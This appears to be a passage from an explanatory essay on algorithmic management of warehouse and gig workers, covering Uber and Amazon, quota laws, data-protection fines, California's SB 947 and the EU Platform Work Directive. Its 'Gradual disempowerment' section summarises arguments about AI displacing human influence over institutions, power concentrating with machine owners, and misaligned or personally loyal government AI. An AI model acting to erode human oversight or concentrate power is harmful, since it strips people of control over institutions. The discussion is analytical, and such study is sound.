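The Uber drivers could win these cases without being employees, because data-protection law also covers contractors. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused to treat all Uber drivers as employees, according to Eurofound's *Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers*. But employment status matters when someone gets hurt, because employers are normally liable for accidents their employees cause at work.

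Many drivers of Amazon-branded vans in the United States work for small firms that Amazon calls delivery service partners. These firms hire, pay and dismiss the drivers. Amazon supplies the routes and the app, and sets the standards by which it judges each firm. Amazon therefore has the most control over the pace of work, but it is not the drivers' formal employer.

Suppose adding ten stops to a route saves a retailer $20 a day but raises the expected cost of accidents by $30 a day. If the retailer employed the driver, it would not add the stops. If a subcontractor bears the $30, the retailer gains by adding them, although the two firms together lose $10 a day. The subcontractor could ask for a higher fee to cover the risk, but it has little bargaining power if the retailer is its only customer.

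Subcontracting has advantages. A local firm may know the area, and its drivers can probably reach their boss more easily than Cavagnaro could reach anyone at Amazon. But if the app sets the route, the boss may not be able to change it.

Some American authorities have considered who has control, not only what the contracts say. In 2024 a regional office of the National Labor Relations Board made a preliminary finding that Amazon was a joint employer of drivers at a partner firm in Palmdale, California. That year, a jury in Georgia found Amazon mostly at fault after a partner firm's driver hit a child. Amazon maintains that the partner firms are independent and employ their own drivers.

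### Whether software is easier to hold to account

A supervisor who dislikes a worker can invent a reason to fire them and leave no trace of the real one. Software applies the same rule to everyone, and investigators can test it in ways they couldn't test a person, such as by changing the name or age in a driver's file to see whether the score changes. A former Amazon vice president told Kantor and colleagues that the company's founder, Jeff Bezos, saw automated assessments of job applicants as consistent and unbiased. Some workers also thought the warehouse system was fair to anyone who followed the rules.

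Good records can reveal unfairness that no individual worker could see. According to internal documents from 2019, Black workers at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse were almost 50% more likely to be fired than their white colleagues. Amazon said it could not confirm the data without knowing more about the source. The figure doesn't show whether software, managers or something else caused the gap.

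Software can be more accountable than a supervisor only if its data is correct and the company records the reasons for each decision as well as the result. Someone independent must also be able to examine those records, and someone must have the power to reverse a bad decision. Amazon's attendance system applied its rules consistently, but it sent warnings to workers because nobody had entered their approved leave. Uber had information about its decisions but withheld it from drivers. A software error can also affect every warehouse at once, whereas one unfair supervisor affects perhaps 50 people. A correction can spread just as quickly, but only if someone listens to the first people who complain.

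### Gradual disempowerment

Companies and governments that can run without people may have less reason to answer to them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that large institutions serve people for two reasons. People deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people to do their work. Even a dictator needs soldiers and clerks, who may refuse an order they find intolerable, and most governments need taxpayers. Governments that rely on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

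If AI replaces most human work, both kinds of influence could weaken, even if no AI ever tries to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, because a company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. Companies that no longer need workers could then use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion. In the worst case, people would permanently lose the ability to direct resources or even to meet their basic needs. They acknowledge that automated government might have less low-level corruption and provide better services, at least for a while.

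Amazon's experience in the spring of 2020 is a small example of an institution needing people. Almost a third of its 500,000 American workers were staying home, Kantor and colleagues report. Amazon offered an extra $2 an hour, double pay for overtime and unlimited unpaid leave. It ended the unlimited leave after April to make people come back, and the extra pay as they returned. Company officials said the extra pay had been an incentive to show up, not compensation for danger. Amazon would not have needed this incentive if its warehouses had been fully automated. But this was one company in a pandemic, and fear of bad publicity may also have made it more generous.

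Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. If wages disappear, income goes to the people who own the machines, so he expects power to end up with a small group unless the AI is misaligned, meaning it doesn't pursue what its users want. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He adds that a problem that develops slowly leaves time to respond, and that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

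A comment in reply, *Also very rough response*, raises the question of whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it serves the state in general, officials may rubber-stamp its decisions, as Uber's risk team apparently did. If it serves the president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship. Davidson's correction seems right about who would hold power, but it is little comfort to a dismissed driver, because a few owners with obedient software would have even less need to explain themselves than a company does now.

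In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. They include only feedback loops that make matters worse, but people have often responded to new technology by organizing against it or changing the rules. Jedlička thinks even the expectation of very powerful AI could set off major conflicts before such AI arrives.

The Uber cases and the union contract at Amazon's Delta warehouse support this objection. In the Uber cases, drivers complained, a union helped them sue, and a regulator eventually imposed a huge fine. But workers who bargain rely partly on the company needing their labor, so their position would weaken as machines replaced them. A driver's legal right to an explanation doesn't depend on whether Uber needs drivers, though it does require courts and regulators that are willing to enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues would point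 out that people still staff those institutions too.

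## Laws and designs meant to restore checks

Uber's fine came long after the first drivers lost access to their accounts. Some unions and lawmakers in California and the European Union have tried to build checks into the work before anyone gets hurt or fired. Their remedies restore different safeguards that organizations tend to lose when they are run for throughput.

| Remedy | What it restores | Example | Main weakness |
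|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Workers' ability to dispute a target | California's warehouse quota law | Knowing the rate doesn't lower it |
| Limits on monitoring | Short pauses that nobody has to explain | The French case against Amazon | Authorities disagree about how much data a warehouse needs |
| Human review | Someone who can answer for a decision | The EU's Platform Work Directive | The reviewer may approve everything |
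| Consultation | Local knowledge, before a change takes effect | Joint safety committees | The employer can listen and do nothing |
| Limits on pace | Time to rest and to check | Nurse-to-patient ratios | One number may not suit every job |
| Stop authority | A chance to halt harm as it happens | The right to leave dangerous work | Slow injuries rarely count as emergencies |

### Warehouse quota laws

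California's warehouse quota law, AB 701, took effect in January 2022. It covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)* defines a quota as a required speed or amount of work that an employee can be penalized for missing. The definition includes having to clear a moving conveyor.

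Employers must give each worker a written description of every quota and of the discipline they could face for failing to meet it. Workers who think a quota has made them miss a break or work unsafely can ask for data on their work speed over the last 90 days, and the employer has 21 days to supply it. If the employer punishes a worker within 90 days of the worker's first such request in a year, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise.

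AB 701 bars quotas that keep workers from taking their breaks, using the restroom (including the walk there) or following safety rules, but it sets no maximum speed. Whether a quota is lawful may therefore depend on how fast the worker is. For example, a packer who seals 60 boxes an hour and spends 35 minutes of an eight-hour shift on rest breaks and restroom trips has time for 445 boxes. A quota of 480 would be unlawful for this packer, who could meet it only by skipping the breaks and restroom trips. A colleague who seals 70 an hour could take the same time off and still finish 519.

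That ambiguity gives some support to employers' complaints. Business groups called the bill unnecessary and said it would lead to more lawsuits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The law firm McGuireWoods warned in *California Enacts New Law Targeting Warehouse Distribution Center Production Quotas* that workers might use the law to attack legitimate standards. But an employer can avoid most of this risk by setting targets that a slower worker can meet while taking breaks.

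In May 2024 California's labor commissioner cited Amazon for 59,017 violations at two warehouses, in Moreno Valley and Redlands, because it had not given workers written quotas. The penalties, at $100 per violation, totaled $5,901,700, 404 Media reports. Amazon argued that it didn't need a quota system because it evaluated workers against their peers.

Amazon's argument has some logic. A worker who has to stay out of the slowest 5% can't know the required speed until everyone else has finished, so there may be no number to write down. The commissioner rejected the argument. If it succeeded, any warehouse could escape the law by ranking its workers against each other, and those workers would know even less about what they had to do to keep their jobs. Amazon appealed and was still awaiting a hearing in mid-2024, according to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse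 Worker Safety Rules*. No decision seems to have been published since.

The penalty is almost 70 times the largest fine Washington State imposed on Amazon over the pace of work. Washington failed to prove that the pace was hazardous, and it is much easier to prove that a document is missing. But Amazon could comply by handing out the document without changing the pace.

New York, Oregon, Washington and Minnesota have passed similar laws. Minnesota's also requires the state to investigate when a warehouse's injury rate is at least 30% above the industry average. Amazon's national warehouse rate in 2023 would have exceeded that threshold, at 35% above the average for all US warehouses. This rule directs inspectors to the warehouses where workers are hurt most often, but it also gives employers a reason to record fewer injuries.

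There is no good evidence yet on whether quota laws reduce injuries. Amazon's national injury rate can't show whether they do because it mixes states with and without these laws. A researcher could compare how injury rates changed in similar warehouses on either side of a border between a state with a quota law and a state without one.

### Limits on what employers may record

In December 2023 the French data-protection regulator, CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million, mostly over three indicators drawn from workers' scanners. One flagged anyone who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Another recorded any gap between scans of ten minutes or more, and the third recorded gaps of one to ten minutes. CNIL accepted that Amazon needed live data to run a warehouse and to help workers in difficulty. It objected to measuring interruptions so precisely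 that workers might have to justify every pause, and to keeping such detailed data on everyone for 31 days.

Amazon called the findings factually incorrect and reserved the right to appeal. It said such systems were standard in the industry and necessary for safety, quality and efficiency. It also said it would switch off the 1.25-second indicator and raise the idle-time threshold from 10 to 30 minutes.

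Ten months earlier, in February 2023, a German court had allowed similar monitoring. The data-protection authority in Lower Saxony had ordered Amazon to stop continuously collecting performance data on workers at its warehouse in Winsen, near Hamburg, but the administrative court in Hanover overturned the order. It accepted that Amazon needed the data to move staff around when the workload changed, and that the data also allowed more objective feedback.

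Both cases applied the same European data-protection law, so employers have some grounds for calling it vague. CNIL's distinction between running the building and evaluating workers is still useful. A company needs to know within minutes that a station has stopped, but it can judge a worker's performance on weekly totals, which don't show a five-minute pause.

Lawmakers have gone further with data about emotions. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. California passed its own limits in September 2026 (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*). Nicolle Pillion answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, where her hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). A ban can make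 sense in cases like hers because telling her about the score wouldn't make it a better measure of empathy.

### California's "No Robo Bosses" bills

In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 7, a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people and required written notice to workers and job applicants about the use of such software. NetChoice, a technology industry group, had asked for the veto. Newsom objected that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", according to the National Law Review. That was a reasonable criticism of the notices, since a program that fills in a shift calendar doesn't threaten anyone's job, but it was a weaker reason to reject the ban on automatic firing.

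The bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, tried again in 2026 with SB 947. Fisher Phillips (2026), an employers' law firm, notes that the new bill replaced advance notice to workers with notice only after an employer has used the software against them. Newsom signed it on September 30, and it applies from July 1, 2027. No other US state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

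An employer that relies *solely* on software to fire someone will break the law. If it relies *primarily* on software, it must have a person corroborate the result, tell the worker so, name a contact for the worker, and describe the data on request. The employer may not use a result that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds misleading.

CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that the reviewer can look at evaluations, personnel files and interviews with witnesses. But the reviewer may also rely on the data the software used, in which case the review may not be an independent check. When Amazon's attendance system wrongly recorded Dan Cavagnaro as absent, a reviewer who looked only at the attendance record would have confirmed the mistake.

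The legislature weakened the bill. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that lawmakers removed workers' right to sue and replaced a copy of 12 months of data with a description of it. They also changed "worker" to "employee" and took out "deactivation", so the law probably won't help ride-hailing drivers who work as contractors.

The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, but that could be enough to get employers to do a proper review, because a review is cheap. In the earlier example of the delivery drivers, a 20-minute review cost about $10 more than a 15-second approval. An employer that cared only about money would do the review if it thought the chance of being fined for skipping it was above 2%. The labor commissioner can also order an employer to reinstate a worker, which gives employers another reason to comply.

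Employers may argue that human review will bring back the inconsistency they bought software to avoid. If reviewers recorded their reason for each reversal, an auditor could check whether they were treating similar cases alike. SB 947 also treats software more strictly than people, since someone fired on a supervisor's hunch gets no notice under it, and some companies may respond by going back to hunches.

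Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions wanted, Johnson reports. A new California law requires employers to disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff, according to *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Such a rule might have made Block say how many of its job cuts were due to AI, though a company with several reasons for a layoff could still choose which to emphasize.

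### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) goes further than SB 947 but covers fewer kinds of work. It applies to companies that use software to organize work for customers through an app or website, such as ride-hailing and food delivery. Platforms may not use automated systems to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state, their private conversations, or anything they do while neither working nor looking for work. They also may not use data to predict whether someone will join a union or to infer traits such as religion or health.

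Only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons, provide someone to discuss the decision with, and answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within another two weeks or, if it can't, pay compensation. Reviewers must have the training and authority to override the software, and the platform can't punish them for doing so. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its systems affect people, with workers' representatives taking part.

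Mistaken deactivations seem common enough to justify such checks. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that in a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. The first figure could be too high, because people who have lost an account may be more willing to answer such a survey. The second suggests that a platform that doesn't let people appeal could leave many mistaken deactivations uncorrected.

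Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Citing the news site EUobserver, Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. Simet and Bacciarelli write that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline* that unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing protections.

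The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has written it into national law. Drivers in countries that are late have to rely on older data-protection law, as the drivers who sued Uber in Amsterdam did. The EU's Court of Justice can fine late governments, and it fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting rules that protect whistleblowers.

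The directive's rules on data and human review protect contractors, but those on workplace safety and on consultation about new systems mainly protect employees. It does make employee status easier to claim, because a platform that controls someone's work must prove that they are not an employee. Riders hired by subcontractors are another difficulty. Germany's upper house wants platforms to employ food couriers directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, agree that banning subcontracting would help. Most Amazon packers fall outside the directive altogether, since a warehouse that uses similar software on its own employees isn't a platform.

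### Rules for other European workplaces

The AI Act covers more workplaces. It classes AI as high-risk if an employer uses it to hire, promote or dismiss people, to monitor their performance, or to allocate tasks according to their behavior or personal traits. Employers will have to tell workers before using such a system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign people with the training and authority to oversee it.

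These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027, at the latest, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament and national governments each backed that date in March 2026. With the delay, companies won't have to guess what the standards will require, but workers will wait another 16 months for protections the EU agreed on in 2024.

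The Act also has few provisions on simpler software. A rule that flags everyone with an hour of idle time may not count as AI at all, and a program that moves whoever is free to the busiest station may not be assigning work based on anyone's behavior or traits. In December 2025 the Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workers. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* lists guidance on the subject, which can help a willing employer but which a packer cannot enforce.

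### Telling a review from a rubber stamp

Most of these laws depend on a person catching the software's mistakes. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. Green argues that a nominal human check can make matters worse by making a bad system look acceptable. He would require agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

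A regulator could test whether a company's reviewer is doing the job by checking a fairly small sample of flagged cases. Suppose half of the company's flags are wrong and a conscientious reviewer would catch 80% of the wrong ones. That reviewer would reverse 40% of all flags, so the chance of finding no reversals in 20 randomly chosen cases would be 0.6²⁰, or about one in 27,000. If the regulator found none, the company's reviewer would almost certainly not be doing the job.

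A more accurate system is harder to test. If only 5% of flags are wrong, the same reviewer reverses 4% of all flags, so a sample of 20 cases has a 44% chance of containing no reversals. The regulator would need 113 cases to get that chance below 1%. It could instead insert cases with known errors, as a software firm can plant faults to test its reviewers.

### Giving workers a say

Joint safety committees, on which managers and workers discuss hazards, have a longer record than any rule on algorithms. Barry Reilly, Pierella Paci and Peter Holl (1995) compared British manufacturing plants and found 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 employees where unions appointed all the worker representatives on these committees than where management handled safety without consulting anyone. Plants with union-appointed representatives may have been safer for other reasons, such as better managers.

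It is easier for a law to require a safety committee than to make it effective. After Oregon made committees compulsory in 1991, David Weil found that they strengthened the enforcement of safety rules mainly in unionized workplaces. Workers without a union may be reluctant to point out a hazard that their boss doesn't want to hear about. A union backs the 14 days' notice in the contract at Amazon's Delta warehouse, so someone is more likely to use it.

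Consultation has the most force when an employer can't go ahead without it. In April 2020 a French court found that Amazon had not properly involved staff representatives in assessing the risk from Covid-19. The court limited Amazon to handling essential goods until it did so, with large penalties for violations. Amazon closed its six French warehouses for about a month and reopened them after reaching an agreement with staff representatives. The dispute was expensive, but an order without penalties would probably have achieved less.

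Unions have also negotiated limits on monitoring. UPS's 2023 contract with the Teamsters union bars cameras that face the driver, and the union's contracts have long restricted when the company can fire someone based solely on tracking data. UPS can still track its trucks and use ORION, its routing software, so a company can accept limits like these and still plan efficiently. The camera ban does make it harder to catch a driver who is looking at a phone.

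Workers have built some tools of their own. In 2020, when the American delivery company Shipt changed how it calculated pay, workers and the researcher Dana Calacci made a tool that collected pay records by text message. About 40% of the workers who took part were earning at least 10% less under the new formula. They were volunteers, and workers whose pay had fallen had more reason to join, but the tool gave them evidence the company had not provided. Much less evidence exists on software that workers design to assign work.

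Consultation might also prevent simple mistakes. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been sick or on strike. If consulted, riders could have told the company that people miss shifts for different reasons.

### Caps on pace

The most direct remedy is to limit how much work an employer can demand of each person. Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals. California has limited the number of patients per nurse since 2004, with different limits for different wards. J. Paul Leigh and colleagues (2015) compared injury rates there and in other states before and after the change, and estimated that the law reduced injuries and illnesses among registered nurses by about a third. Because the comparison covers only one state with such a law, other changes in California could account for part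 of the drop.

Employers usually object to a cap because of its cost. Queensland, Australia, introduced nurse ratios at 27 hospitals in 2016. Matthew McHugh and colleagues (2021) compared them with 28 other hospitals and estimated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost. Those estimated savings came from patients needing less hospital care, so a warehouse that limits its packers' pace can't expect the same. It would have to recover the cost through fewer injuries, lower turnover and fewer errors, or charge customers a little more.

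A cap can also limit the wrong thing. In January 2025 the US Department of Agriculture published a study of poultry plants, where federal rules limit line speed. Workers' risk of musculoskeletal disorders depended more on how many pieces each person handled per minute than on line speed, because plants with faster lines could put more people on them. On the packing line, hiring a second packer raised throughput by half without making either packer work faster. A cap on the building's output would have prevented that harmless gain, unlike a cap on each packer's output.

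Caps should also differ between jobs, since 216 light items an hour may be safer than 100 heavy ones. Amazon's researchers calculated a limit for one job in one type of warehouse, so a company with enough data can work out job-specific limits. A regulator could require such a company to publish its limits and then hold the company to them.

### The right to stop

French workers can leave a situation that they reasonably believe poses a serious and immediate danger, and their employer can't dock their pay for leaving. The American right is narrower. A worker generally has to face a real risk of death or serious injury, have asked the employer to remove it, and have no time to wait for an inspector.

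Both rights suit a gas leak or a broken forklift better than the rate a picker must meet, because a shoulder that will fail after 200,000 more picks isn't in immediate danger on any particular afternoon. A useful rule for this kind of harm would let workers pause when a joint starts to hurt, without the pause counting as time off task. Few laws provide for this, so it depends on the employer or a union contract.

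The AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interrupt them with a "stop button or a similar procedure". In a warehouse, a supervisor might use one to halt an automatic reassignment while a truck is unloading. Like Toyota's cord, the button will work only if nobody is blamed for using it.
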